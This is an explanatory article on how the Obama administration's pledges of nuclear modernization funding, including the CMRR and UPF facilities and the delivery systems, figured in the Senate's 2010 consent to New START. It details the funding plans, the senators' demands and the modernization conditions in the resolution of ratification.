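# Nuclear modernization funding as the price of Senate ratification of New START

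## What did New START require, and how does the Senate approve a treaty?

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that capped their strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons each could fire at the other's territory. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. Obama could not ratify it without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so he needed Republican votes. While he sought them, his administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex, the laboratories and plants that design, make, test and maintain American nuclear warheads. It also promised to renew the land-based missiles, the submarines and their missiles, and the bombers that deliver those warheads. All of this work is called modernization. The Senate consented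 on 22 December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, and people still dispute how much the promised money affected the vote.

### The treaty's limits

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) sets three ceilings in its Article II. Each country could have no more than:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
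- 800 missile launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

The last ceiling covered empty silos and submarine tubes, test launchers, and bombers under repair, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of launchers ready to load. Both countries had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet these limits. Each chose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers within them.

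The original START treaty of 1991 allowed 6,000 warheads, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the new warhead limit about 30 percent below the top of the 2002 range and 74 percent below the 1991 figure. The real cut was smaller, because each deployed bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry. Walker's *Senate Consideration of New START*, a spring 2010 briefing, put actual deployments at about 2,126 American strategic warheads and 2,600 Russian ones. She noted that Russian media were already reporting that Russia could keep some 2,100 under the new rules.

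For many supporters, the inspections mattered as much as the limits on weapons. Inspections had ended when START expired on 5 December 2009. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data and an identifying mark for every missile and bomber. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US strategic forces, told senators that without the treaty his planners would have to guess at Russia's forces and would end up building too little or too much.

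New START did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range, tactical nuclear weapons. Russia had far more tactical weapons than the United States. Article V explicitly allowed both countries to modernize and replace their strategic arms. The treaty therefore neither prevented nor required a larger American nuclear budget.

The treaty's only binding restriction on missile defense, also in Article V, barred both countries from putting missile defense interceptors in launchers built for offensive missiles, or offensive missiles in launchers built for interceptors. Silos that the United States had already converted were exempt. Walker recounts that the head of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress he had no plans to convert any more, and that a new silo would cost less than a conversion.

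The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended by up to five. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by the full five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. No successor was ready when the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration did not answer a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within them as long as the United States did.

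### How the Senate consents

The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. In *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an interview about his years drafting legal texts for senators, Rynearson describes the Senate's consent as necessary but not sufficient, because a president who has it may still decide not to ratify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) sets out the steps. The president submits the treaty to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can send it to the full Senate, with or without a recommendation, or take no action. On the floor, senators may propose changes to the treaty itself, but their final vote is on a separate document, the resolution of ratification, which states that the Senate consents and lists any terms it attaches. Changes to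 either document need only a simple majority, while the final vote needs two-thirds.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, 67 must vote yes, and 34 can block it. In the spring of 2010, Walker counted on 57 Democrats and estimated that the administration was ten votes short. Three Republicans were absent for the vote itself, which lowered the threshold to 65 of the 97 senators voting.

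Opponents who disliked the treaty's wording could try to amend the text or attach terms to the resolution. If the Senate amends the text, the president cannot ratify the treaty without reopening negotiations with the other country, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains. Supporters of New START repeatedly said that any amendment to the text would kill the treaty. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, who voted no, answered that this was "just not true", since senators had sent treaties back before. His side lost every vote on amending the text. By contrast, most terms attached to the resolution required nothing of Russia, so there was much more room to bargain over them, and a senator with demands about American budgets could hope to get something in writing.

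The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) prints the New START resolution, which divides its terms into three types and defines each type.

| Type | Legal effect | An example from the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Binds the president | He must report to two Senate committees every January on how both countries are carrying out the treaty |
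| Understanding | Goes into the instrument of ratification, the signed document that the United States hands to Russia | A long-range missile launched from a railcar counts under the treaty's limits |
| Declaration | States the Senate's intent | The Senate expects briefings on Russian compliance at least four times a year |

The Congressional Research Service notes that these labels come more from Senate practice than from settled law. Only "reservation" has a definition in international law: it changes a country's obligations under a treaty. The New START resolution contains no provision labeled a reservation. A president can refuse to ratify a treaty if the Senate's terms are unacceptable, but ratifying it means accepting those terms.

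The committee's draft resolution had ten conditions, three understandings and thirteen declarations. The version the Senate passed had fourteen conditions, three understandings and twelve declarations. Several of the conditions concern modernization and require the president to make certain statements and requests. They could not fund modernization, because the Senate cannot appropriate money by consenting to a treaty.

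### How Congress pays for nuclear weapons

The House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, but it has a full say in funding for nuclear weapons, which goes through three stages. Each year the president sends Congress a request. The armed services committees of both chambers then write an authorization act, which approves programs and recommends funding amounts. Agencies can spend money only once it is provided by an appropriation, a separate law that usually covers a single year.

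The amounts approved at these stages can differ widely. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) gives a current example. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons complex, requested $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved a bill to authorize almost exactly that amount, but the House Appropriations Committee approved $27.07 billion, or 17 percent less. Republicans held the presidency and the majority on both committees.

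A ten-year spending plan like the one Obama offered is a forecast of ten annual budget requests. Congress must approve the money for each request separately, and most of those decisions fall to Congresses not yet elected when the plan is made. A president can promise only to request the money, and only for as long as he is in office.

The money also runs through two departments. The Energy Department, through the NNSA, pays for warheads and the facilities that make and maintain them, mostly from an account called Weapons Activities. The Defense Department pays for the delivery systems. For fiscal year 2014, a few years after the treaty vote, the Congressional Budget Office put the request at $9.7 billion for the Defense Department's delivery systems and $8.3 billion for the Energy Department's weapons work and laboratories. Separate subcommittees write the appropriations bills that cover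 the two. The Energy Department's weapons money is in the energy and water bill, where it competes with dams and river projects. So if a president promises a plutonium building and a new bomber at the same time, Congress may fund one and not the other.

### What a side payment is

A side payment is something of value that a domestic actor receives in return for supporting an agreement, but that is not part of the agreement's terms. Suppose six neighbors own an apartment building together and need five votes to hire a roofer. Two of them live on the ground floor, have never had a leak, and see no reason to pay. One of them agrees to vote yes if the others will have the hallway repainted. The repainting is not part of the roofer's contract and does not affect the roofer.

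New START did not mention funding for American laboratories, and Russia gave up nothing in return for it. In its report to the full Senate, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee came close to saying that the subject did not belong in the report. The committee called its inquiry into the upkeep of warheads "an unusual departure", which it made because the issue had been raised so often, even though the treaty did not limit the development, testing or production of nuclear weapons.

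Side payments and conditions are easy to confuse. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, a conservative think tank's guide to the Senate's options on an earlier arms treaty, described conditions as "the price it demands for granting its consent". That is often right, but a condition can also require very little, such as an annual report, and a president can commit large sums in his budget without any condition. When a side payment is also made a condition, the condition puts it in writing.

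The phrase "in return for" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Money that a president would have spent anyway is not given in return for votes, even if it pleases the senators whose votes he needs. Obama had already asked Congress for a larger weapons budget before he signed the treaty. Walker read that request as an attempt to head off Republican criticism. Obama could equally have judged that old buildings needed replacing, and he probably had both reasons.

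### From signature to vote

Congress linked the treaty to the budget before negotiations ended. Section 1251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010 required the president to send a ten-year plan, with cost estimates, for the warheads, the weapons complex and the delivery systems. The deadline for this plan, known as the 1251 report, depended on when he submitted the treaty.

| Date | Event |
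|---|---|
| 8 April 2010 | Obama and Medvedev sign the treaty in Prague |
| 13 May | Obama submits it to the Senate, and the 1251 report goes to Congress the same day |
| 29 April to 15 July | The Foreign Relations Committee holds twelve hearings, the last of them with the directors of the three weapons laboratories |
| 16 September | The committee approves the treaty, 14 to 4 |
| 2 November | Republicans gain seats in the midterm elections |
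| November | The administration sends Congress an updated 1251 report with more money in it |
| 22 December | The Senate consents, 71 to 26 |
| 5 February 2011 | The two governments exchange instruments of ratification in Munich, and the treaty enters into force |

Three Republicans voted yes in committee: Richard Lugar of Indiana, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia. A fifth opponent, Jim DeMint of South Carolina, missed the vote and wrote afterwards that he would have voted no.

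The election made the timing of the vote a matter for bargaining. Senators who had lost or retired kept their seats until the start of January, so the Senate could still act in the weeks between, known as the lame-duck session. If it had not finished with the treaty by then, the rules would have sent it back to the Foreign Relations Committee, which would have had to approve it again before a new Senate with more Republicans could take it up. The administration would then have needed more Republican votes. Any Republican who could credibly threaten delay therefore had leverage that autumn, and Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, to whom most of his party deferred on nuclear weapons, was asking whether there was time for a vote at all.

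## What did Republican senators ask for, and how much new money were they offered?

Republican senators first asked Obama for a plan to renew the nuclear arsenal, and then for more money than the plan contained. By August 2010 the administration had offered $80 billion over ten years for Weapons Activities, the main NNSA account. That month Senator Kyl put the shortfall at up to $10 billion. In November the administration raised its offer to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion, which was about $15 billion or $16 billion more than ten years of spending at the 2011 level.

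### Gates's argument

Robert Gates was George W. Bush's last defense secretary, and Obama kept him in the job. In *Nuclear Weapons and Deterrence in the 21st Century*, a speech at a Washington think tank, Gates (2008) described American warheads as safe, secure and reliable but called their long-term prognosis "bleak".

Engineers had designed the warheads for a limited life and expected to replace them. Since the last American nuclear test in 1992, they have instead kept the old ones working by changing worn parts, and each change takes a weapon further from the design that worked in a test. People who knew the designs were also leaving. Half the scientists at the weapons laboratories were over 50, and the NNSA had lost more than a quarter of its workforce since the mid-1990s. A government finds it harder to give up warheads when it has less confidence in the ones it would keep. Gates concluded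 that the United States could not keep a credible deterrent and also shrink its stockpile without "either resorting to testing our stockpile or pursuing a modernization program".

Gates used "modernization" to mean one project, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that was supposed to need no explosive test. Cole Harvey, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that Congress gave the program $25 million in 2006 and $36 million in 2007, then stopped funding it and withdrew its authorization in the defense act for fiscal year 2010. Republicans kept quoting Gates's sentence after Congress had ended the program.

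His technical claim was open to challenge. Harvey cites a 2006 scientific panel that estimated that most plutonium cores would last at least a century. In 2009 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, found no evidence that accumulated changes had made the warheads harder to certify, and thought existing methods could extend their lives for decades. These findings weaken the case for a new warhead, but they are much less relevant to Gates's worry about retiring staff and have no bearing on whether the buildings were fit to work in.

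### How the plan became law

Kyl first tried to tie the treaty to the arsenal with an amendment that would have prohibited any reductions under the new treaty until the administration had met a list of his demands, according to *The Kyl Amendment* (2009), a post by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Kyl settled for a much weaker provision, which Congress passed into law and which required a report.

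On 23 July 2009 six senators wrote to Obama asking for a plan, with funding estimates for ten years, to accompany the treaty when he submitted it. The Republicans were Kyl, McCain and Lugar, and the Democrats were Carl Levin, John Kerry and Robert Byrd. The plan was to "enhance" the safety, security and reliability of the warheads, "modernize" the weapons complex and "maintain" the delivery systems.

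Section 1251, which became law on 28 October 2009, uses the same three verbs. Its text appears in a note to the U.S. Code section *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*. The president had to send the report to the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees of both chambers, so the House also received the spending plan. Congress added a statement of opinion, with no legal force, that modernization was "key to enabling further reductions" and that the president should request adequate money from fiscal year 2011 onward. The section did not require Congress to provide the money, or the Senate to wait for it before voting on the treaty.

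People began to disagree almost at once about what the senators wanted modernized. Kyl wrote in an article that the six senators had made clear that modernization of "the nuclear deterrent" must accompany ratification. Lewis printed the letter and replied that this was "not even remotely" what it said, since the senators had applied the word "modernize" only to the complex. The difference mattered because a government can build a new laboratory without designing a new warhead. Lewis also doubted that "modernize" had any technical meaning. Engineers were already fitting an old warhead, the W76, with a fuse that gave it a new capability, and he thought that counted as modernization.

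### The letter of 41 senators

On 15 December 2009, all 40 Republican senators and Joe Lieberman, an independent, wrote to Obama that further reductions could not be in the national interest "in the absence of a significant program to modernize our nuclear deterrent", as CBS News reported in *Senators Call for Nuclear Upgrades as Part of Treaty*. Ratification required 67 votes, so Obama needed at least eight of the signers.

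The signers wanted money for a modern warhead, with approaches to life extension "involving replacement, or possibly, component reuse". They also wanted to extend the lives of the existing B61 bomb and W76 warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joined at the Hip*.

The senators wrote to Obama that section 1251 already required a plan to modernize the deterrent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What the strategic posture commission really says about nuclear reductions and modernization* (2010) replied that they had grossly distorted the act, which did not mention new warheads. The Center was right about the wording of the law. But the letter was a political demand from more than enough senators to defeat the treaty, and they could ask for more than the law required.

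They did not get the new warhead, because the administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy published in April 2010, allowed only upgrades of existing warheads. By then the Republican leadership was also pressing Obama on the budget. The Washington Times (2010) quoted a March letter in which Kyl and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Obama that his success in getting the plan "fully funded" could significantly affect how the Senate considered the treaty.

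### The state of the complex

Kyl and Corker (2010) made the fullest Republican case on the budget late, in *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, a memo of 24 November to their party colleagues. They asked them to picture a mechanic in a garage built in 1942, with a leaking roof and aging tools. He looks after eight racing Ferraris that have been in storage for about 30 years. Nobody has started an engine since 1992, but every car must start at the turn of a key. Each now needs a decade-long overhaul, and he will probably not be allowed to start the car afterwards to check his work.

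The administration agreed with the two senators that Weapons Activities had lost about 20 percent of its purchasing power between 2005 and 2010. It said so in the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), the revised version of the 1251 report. Surveillance, the work of taking warheads out of service and examining them for faults, had lost 27 percent between 2005 and 2009. The administration had already raised the surveillance budget from $158 million to $239 million.

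Two buildings dominated the discussion:

- **CMRR**, the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement facility, was to take over from a 60-year-old laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It would support the production of pits, the plutonium cores that set off a warhead. The United States had been able to make very few since it closed its Rocky Flats plant in 1989.
- **UPF**, the Uranium Processing Facility, was to replace a 70-year-old plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made the warheads' uranium parts.

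Kyl and Corker argued that the country could not safely shrink its stockpile until it could make new warheads. Without that ability, it has to keep spares in case one type of warhead proves faulty or a rival becomes more dangerous. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied in *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles* that neither the military nor the laboratory directors thought the treaty's modest cuts had to wait for new factories. The United States would still have many warheads in storage. Kimball also mentioned that the uranium plant was in Corker's home state.

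*Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments*, by Hans Kristensen, quotes an NNSA claim that the cost of the nuclear weapons complex was "essentially independent of the size of the stockpile". The agency said that 500 warheads would need much the same plants and laboratories as 3,500. Kristensen was skeptical, because by the same logic a complex for 8,000 warheads would cost no more than one for 5,000. If the NNSA was even roughly right, though, savings from a smaller arsenal would probably cover little of the spending on buildings that the treaty's opponents wanted.

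### Kyl's $10 billion

In February 2010 Obama requested $7.0 billion for Weapons Activities in fiscal year 2011, $624 million, or nearly 10 percent, more than Congress had provided for 2010. The first 1251 report followed in May, with a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years. *The New START Treaty*, a White House fact sheet released the same day, gives the yearly figures. The senators were unhappy because spending would stay at $7.0 billion in 2012 and rise only to $7.1 billion in 2013. The larger increases would not begin until 2016, when Obama might no longer be president.

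Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, told a Senate committee in July that he was concerned about this delay. Kyl and Corker also complained about where the money came from. By their count, only about $10 billion of the $80 billion was for new work. About half of that came from the Defense Department's budget, and the rest was "savings" the administration expected from low inflation. They doubted those savings would appear.

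Congress gave Republican senators another reason to worry that summer. At a July hearing, a speaker complained that House appropriators had funded water projects in their members' districts but not the full 2011 request for modernization, according to a transcript published by STRATCOM, the military command in charge of nuclear forces.

On 4 August Kyl told reporters that he wanted Congress to appropriate extra money and wanted to see the administration's coming budget plans, so that the program would not "go for a while and peter out". The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* reported that the commitment he sought could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged. Kyl denied that he was setting a price for his support.

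Kyl's colleagues were less careful. Ploughshares' *Kyl Sets Conditions for Backing New START* (2010), a digest of that day's news, quotes Corker estimating "about a $10 billion gap" and McConnell saying of the administration, "All they have to do is find enough money to satisfy Senator Kyl." McConnell was describing the money as the price of ratification. Kyl's denial was accurate in a narrower sense, because he had never said he would vote for the treaty if the money came.

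### The November offer

The administration kept trying to satisfy Kyl. *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (Collina, 2010) cites a White House count of at least 30 meetings or conversations with him or his staff since August 2009, most of them about the NNSA's budget. In September the administration persuaded Congress to include the 2011 increase in a stopgap spending law, which held most other programs at the previous year's level. On 12 November General Chilton and two senior officials from the Defense Department and the NNSA flew to Arizona and spent three hours briefing Kyl on new figures from the 2012 budget request, which presidents do not normally release before February.

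Congress received the updated 1251 report on 17 November. The two plans compare as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | May plan | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 2014 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 2015 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 2016 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 2017 | 8.9 | 8.9–9.0 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 9.2–9.3 |
| 2019 | 8.7 | 9.4–9.6 |
| 2020 | 8.8 | 9.4–9.8 |
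| Ten years | 80.0 | 85.4–86.2 |

The update added between $5.4 billion and $6.2 billion, a little over half of the most Kyl had asked for in August. It also addressed the complaint about delay by putting $4.1 billion of the addition in 2012 through 2016. The figures for later years are a range because the cost of CMRR and UPF was uncertain. The administration left growth in pension costs out of the figures after 2016 because it could not predict that growth.

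How much of the $85 billion was new depends on the baseline. Kyl and Corker wrote that about $70 billion of the original $80 billion was needed just to maintain current operations. That equals ten years of spending at the 2011 request of $7.0 billion. The administration used the same baseline when it described its offer as an increase of $15 billion, or 21 percent. From that baseline, the new money came to between $15.4 billion and $16.2 billion.

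The 2011 request was itself an increase, however. Ten years at the 2010 level of $6.4 billion would have cost $64 billion, which makes the new money $21 billion or $22 billion. But both plans are in the dollars of each future year, so part of every increase would cover higher prices. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, preserving the purchasing power of the 2011 budget would cost nearly $77 billion over the decade, and only about $9 billion of the November plan would buy anything extra. Obama's increase could therefore fairly be described as more than $20 billion or as less than half that, depending on the baseline year and whether inflation is counted.

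Kyl and Corker also looked at what the additional $4.1 billion would buy.

| Purpose | Amount over 2012–2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design and early construction of CMRR and UPF | $340 million | 8% |
| Other construction and maintenance, including an explosives plant in Texas and test facilities at Sandia National Laboratories | about $1.7 billion | 41% |
| Work on the warheads: life extension, surveillance, design and research | about $1.0 billion | 24% |
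| Pensions for contractors' employees | $1.1 billion | 27% |

They accepted that the government had to pay the pensions but did not regard them as modernization. They said much the same of $255 million for the W76, which was needed only because work on that warhead would take longer than planned. Without those two items, about $2.8 billion of the $4.1 billion remains.

Collina and Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex* (2010), wrongly described the $4.1 billion as "mainly" for possible cost increases at the two new facilities, which received the smallest share.

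That small share is surprising, because the estimates for both buildings had risen steeply. The May plan had assumed $2 billion for CMRR and $3.5 billion for UPF. By November the ranges were $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion for CMRR and $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion for UPF, which raised the total from $5.5 billion to between $7.9 billion and $12.3 billion. The administration explained that the designs were only about 10 percent complete when engineers made the first estimates, and were now 45 percent complete. It would not set a firm cost until they were 90 percent complete, which it expected in 2013. If the high estimates proved right, full completion would slip to 2023 for CMRR and 2024 for UPF, though the administration still promised that both would be working by 2020. Most of the cost increase therefore fell after the five years covered by the administration's detailed budgets.

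### Submarines, bombers and missiles

In its May fact sheet, the White House also promised "well over $100 billion" over ten years for delivery systems, separate from the $80 billion. The November update left this figure unchanged.

Much of the money was for weapons the United States already had. Kingston Reif (2010), in *New START and Nuclear Modernization*, quotes a written answer from General Chilton to Senator James Risch of Idaho. Chilton explained that the estimate covered maintaining and upgrading existing bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and replacing the submarines. It did not cover possible successors to the bombers, their cruise missile or the land-based missile, because the Pentagon was still studying them. He still advised the Senate to consent to the treaty, since existing forces would last through its life and there was time to decide on successors.

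The replacement submarine was the only new system with a ten-year budget. That budget was $29.4 billion, including $11.6 billion for research and development. Nearly all of the remaining money, at least $70 billion, was for sustaining and upgrading the existing force. Congress had already given the submarine initial funding in 2010, so it was not a new concession either.

Kyl and Corker went through the remaining systems and asked for firmer promises:

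- **Bomber.** The Pentagon had $1.7 billion in its plans for 2011 to 2015 and no figure after that. It said it would certainly pursue a new bomber but had not chosen a type. The senators wanted the full ten-year cost and an answer on whether the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons.
- **Cruise missile.** The Air Force had set aside about $800 million for development, and expected to begin production around 2025. The senators again asked for a later budget and a commitment to make the missile nuclear-capable.
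- **Land-based missile.** The Air Force was spending about $26 million a year on early studies, and planned to keep the existing Minuteman III until 2030. A recommendation on its successor was due in 2014.

The administration wanted a replacement for the land-based missile that "supports continued reductions" in American nuclear weapons. That phrase alarmed Kyl and Corker, who suspected it could mean no replacement at all. They pressed for a letter from the Defense Department committing the department to new nuclear-capable systems.

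Obama had given skeptics some reason for suspicion. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (The American Presidency Project), which accompanied the first 1251 report, he wrote that his administration was dedicated to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He also promised to maintain an arsenal for as long as such weapons existed. A senator could believe that he meant both and still wonder which would matter more when Obama had to decide on a missile meant to last for decades.

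### Was the budget already generous?

Arms control groups thought the money was enough, and they liked to quote Linton Brooks, who had run the NNSA under George W. Bush. "I'd have killed for that budget", he said in April 2010. But he was talking about the 2011 request of $7.0 billion, and had not yet seen the ten-year plan or the new cost estimates for the buildings. His remark shows that Obama was asking for more than Bush had, but not whether $80 billion would pay for all the work the administration had planned.

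The directors of the three weapons laboratories are better witnesses on that point. On 1 December they wrote to Kerry and Lugar that they were "very pleased" with the update, and that the proposed budgets would sustain the arsenal under the treaty's limits "with adequate confidence and acceptable risk". Their laboratories stood to receive the money, so they had reason to welcome it. But Anastasio, one of the three, had publicly criticized the May plan, so he was evidently willing to complain. His change of view suggests that the November money addressed a real weakness and that Kyl had been right to object in the summer.

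Gates had endorsed the administration's approach in April, before any of the extra money was offered. In his preface to the Nuclear Posture Review, he called its investments and warhead strategy "a credible modernization plan". Kimball complained that Kyl and Corker had quoted Gates's 2008 speech and ignored this later judgment.

Kimball's larger charge was that Kyl could not take "yes" for an answer. Over the summer, Kyl had asked for three things: proof that Congress would fund the 2011 request, an early look at the 2012 budget, and a revised ten-year plan. Kimball said the administration had delivered all three. It had clearly delivered the budget preview and the revised plan, but the 2011 funding was less secure because the stopgap law ran out in December and Congress would have to provide the increase again.

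He also accused the two senators of inconsistency, since they had not objected to the smaller budgets of the Bush years. That was unfair to Kyl, at least, who had sought more money while Bush was still president and there was no treaty to bargain over. In June 2008, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2008), a group opposed to the spending, criticized Kyl and two other Republican senators for seeking to double the money for CMRR to $200 million.

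Some conservatives dismissed the whole offer. A writer for The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation's news site, argued that the administration was taking the extra $4 billion from other defense needs and spending it on laboratories and universities without a clear military purpose. But officials had told Kyl and Corker that the new increases would not come from the Defense Department. The senators' own breakdown shows about a quarter of the money going to work on the warheads and roughly half to buildings and maintenance.

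By late November the two sides were close on the total. Gary Samore, Obama's arms control coordinator, said that the 12 November meeting had produced "basic agreement" on the level of funding. Kyl said only that the offer was "a step in the right direction", according to The Moscow Times' *Key U.S. Lawmaker Noncommittal New START* (2010). The next day, 16 November, he announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before January. But Collina quotes a New York Times report of 25 November in which Kyl conceded that the administration had probably promised as much money as it ever would. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2012), Kyl recalled that he had told the administration its plan was $4 billion to $5 billion short, and that it had agreed and added the money.

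It was still uncertain whether the money would arrive. The Heritage Foundation's *START Follow-On Treaty* had warned that an administration might offer a sound plan, win ratification and then abandon the plan. To reduce that risk for the two big buildings, Kyl and Corker proposed that Congress fund them three years at a time. The administration refused for the moment, arguing that it made no sense to commit the money before engineers had finished 90 percent of the designs. The proposal appealed to the senators largely because it would constrain future Congresses, which was Kimball's objection to it.

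Treaty supporters could threaten the money too. Gates said in November that failure to ratify would put modernization at "high risk", and Lugar told reporters that the country was unlikely to get "either the treaty or modernization unless we get real". Many Democrats were unenthusiastic about nuclear weapons spending and were supporting it alongside an arms control treaty. If Republicans defeated the treaty, they might lose those votes for the budget.

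Kyl and Corker ended their memo by demanding assurances from the members of Congress who write the authorization and appropriations bills that the final budget would match Obama's request. Four senior senators on the Appropriations Committee took up the subject with Obama in December, in letters reprinted in the Congressional Record (2010).

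## What did the Senate's resolution commit the president to on modernization?

The resolution of ratification required Obama to certify that he intended to renew the delivery systems and to request money for CMRR and UPF, the planned plutonium and uranium buildings. It also required the president to report to Congress whenever the weapons budget fell short of the ten-year plan. It did not oblige Congress to provide any money.

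| Provision | Subject | What the president had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 9 | Warheads, laboratories and plants | Report within 60 days if Congress provides less than the plan, or if the work needs more |
| Condition 11 | Missiles, submarines and bombers | Certify, before the treaty enters into force, that he intends to modernize or replace them |
| Condition 13 | CMRR and UPF | Certify, before the treaty enters into force, that he intends to speed up their design and then request full funding |
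| Declaration 12 | Missiles, submarines and bombers | Nothing |

The Foreign Relations Committee wrote condition 9 and declaration 12 in September. Kyl proposed the other two during the floor debate in December.

### The ten-year plan as a minimum

The resolution's strongest language on funding is in Condition 9, in a passage that begins "It is the sense of the Senate that", the phrase senators use for an opinion with no legal force. The passage describes the United States as committed to providing the resources its warheads and laboratories need, "at a minimum at the levels set forth in the President's 10-year plan". All the conditions in the resolution, as printed in the Congressional Record, are "binding upon the President", but the opening phrase suggests that this passage does not set a legal minimum for the budget.

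The wording is also unclear about which plan's total was the minimum. When the committee approved the condition in September, the only plan was the one from May, but the administration had added more than $5 billion by the time the full Senate voted.

The second half of condition 9 does impose a duty, and two events can trigger it. Congress may enact appropriations below the plan, or the work may turn out to need more than the plan estimated. Cost estimates for the two big buildings had risen so fast in 2010 that the second event was likely even if Congress paid in full. In either case the president has 60 days to tell Congress:

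- how he proposes to make up the shortfall;
- how much more money he needs, if any, and for which projects;
- how the shortfall affects the safety, reliability and performance of the nuclear forces;
- "whether and why" it is still in the national interest to remain in the treaty.

The last item partly met a request from John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's October report on the treaty, quotes his view that a failure to modernize could "in an extreme circumstance" be grounds for withdrawing. He wanted the resolution to signal that. Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired Armed Services, wanted the Senate only to urge the president to set clear requirements and request the necessary funds each year. The Foreign Relations Committee offered condition 9 in response to both men. It went further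 than Levin had asked but not as far as McCain wanted, because a president could comply in full by reporting that the treaty was still worth keeping.

Two Republicans tried to go further in December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *42 GOP amendments offered to New START* (2010). Kyl proposed an understanding that failure to fund the plan would be a basis for American withdrawal. Understandings go into the document given to Russia, so the United States would have been telling Moscow that it might leave the treaty over its own budget. John Cornyn of Texas proposed a declaration that a presidential request below the plan would be an extraordinary event jeopardizing the country's supreme interests, which is the treaty's test for withdrawal. This addressed a real gap in condition 9, under which a low request has no consequence until Congress enacts a low appropriation.

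Neither amendment is in the final resolution, and neither could have forced a president to withdraw from the treaty. The State Department described the treaty's withdrawal clause as "self-judging", meaning that each country decides when its supreme interests are in danger. But the amendments would have made it more embarrassing for a president to underfund the plan and stay in the treaty.

### Missiles, submarines and bombers

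Condition 11 required the president to certify that he intended to "modernize or replace" the American nuclear triad, which it lists as a heavy bomber and its cruise missile, a land-based missile, and a submarine and its missile. He also had to certify that he intended to maintain the rocket motor industrial base, the companies that make motors for large missiles.

This was progress for Kyl and Corker, who had complained in November that only the submarine had a ten-year budget. The president now had to endorse a list that included every system they had asked about. But the condition gives no dates, quantities or costs, and the word "or" leaves a wide choice. A president could certify honestly and then keep overhauling the existing Minuteman III missile without ever building a successor.

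Other Republicans wanted to narrow that choice. James Risch of Idaho proposed that the president certify a commitment to develop and deploy a new nuclear-capable bomber and cruise missile. John Thune of South Dakota proposed a similar amendment covering only the bomber. John Barrasso and Mike Enzi of Wyoming, which has a missile base at Cheyenne, wanted the president to keep 450 Minuteman missiles and to study successors to them without assuming further reductions, the assumption that had worried Kyl and Corker.

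The final resolution has none of these requirements. Kyl's looser wording probably survived because Obama could sign it without deciding anything in advance about the systems the Pentagon was still studying. Enzi voted no, citing the lack of "concrete assurances" about the 450 silos as one of his reasons.

Declaration 12 covers the same weapons as condition 11 but in firmer language, committing the United States to "the modernization and replacement" of its delivery systems where the condition has "modernize or replace". But as a declaration, it required nothing. Risch's amendment repeated it word for word and then added a certification, which suggests that he did not think the declaration was worth much by itself.

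Kyl also failed to get a declaration that engineers should consider the full range of life-extension options for each warhead. The resolution therefore did nothing for the senators who had asked a year earlier for a modern replacement warhead.

### Kyl's amendment on the two buildings

Condition 13 began as Kyl's amendment 4892, which the Senate debated on 22 December, the day of the final vote (Congressional Record, *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified*, 2010). Kyl wanted the president to request "advanced funding" for CMRR and UPF, meaning several years' money from Congress at once.

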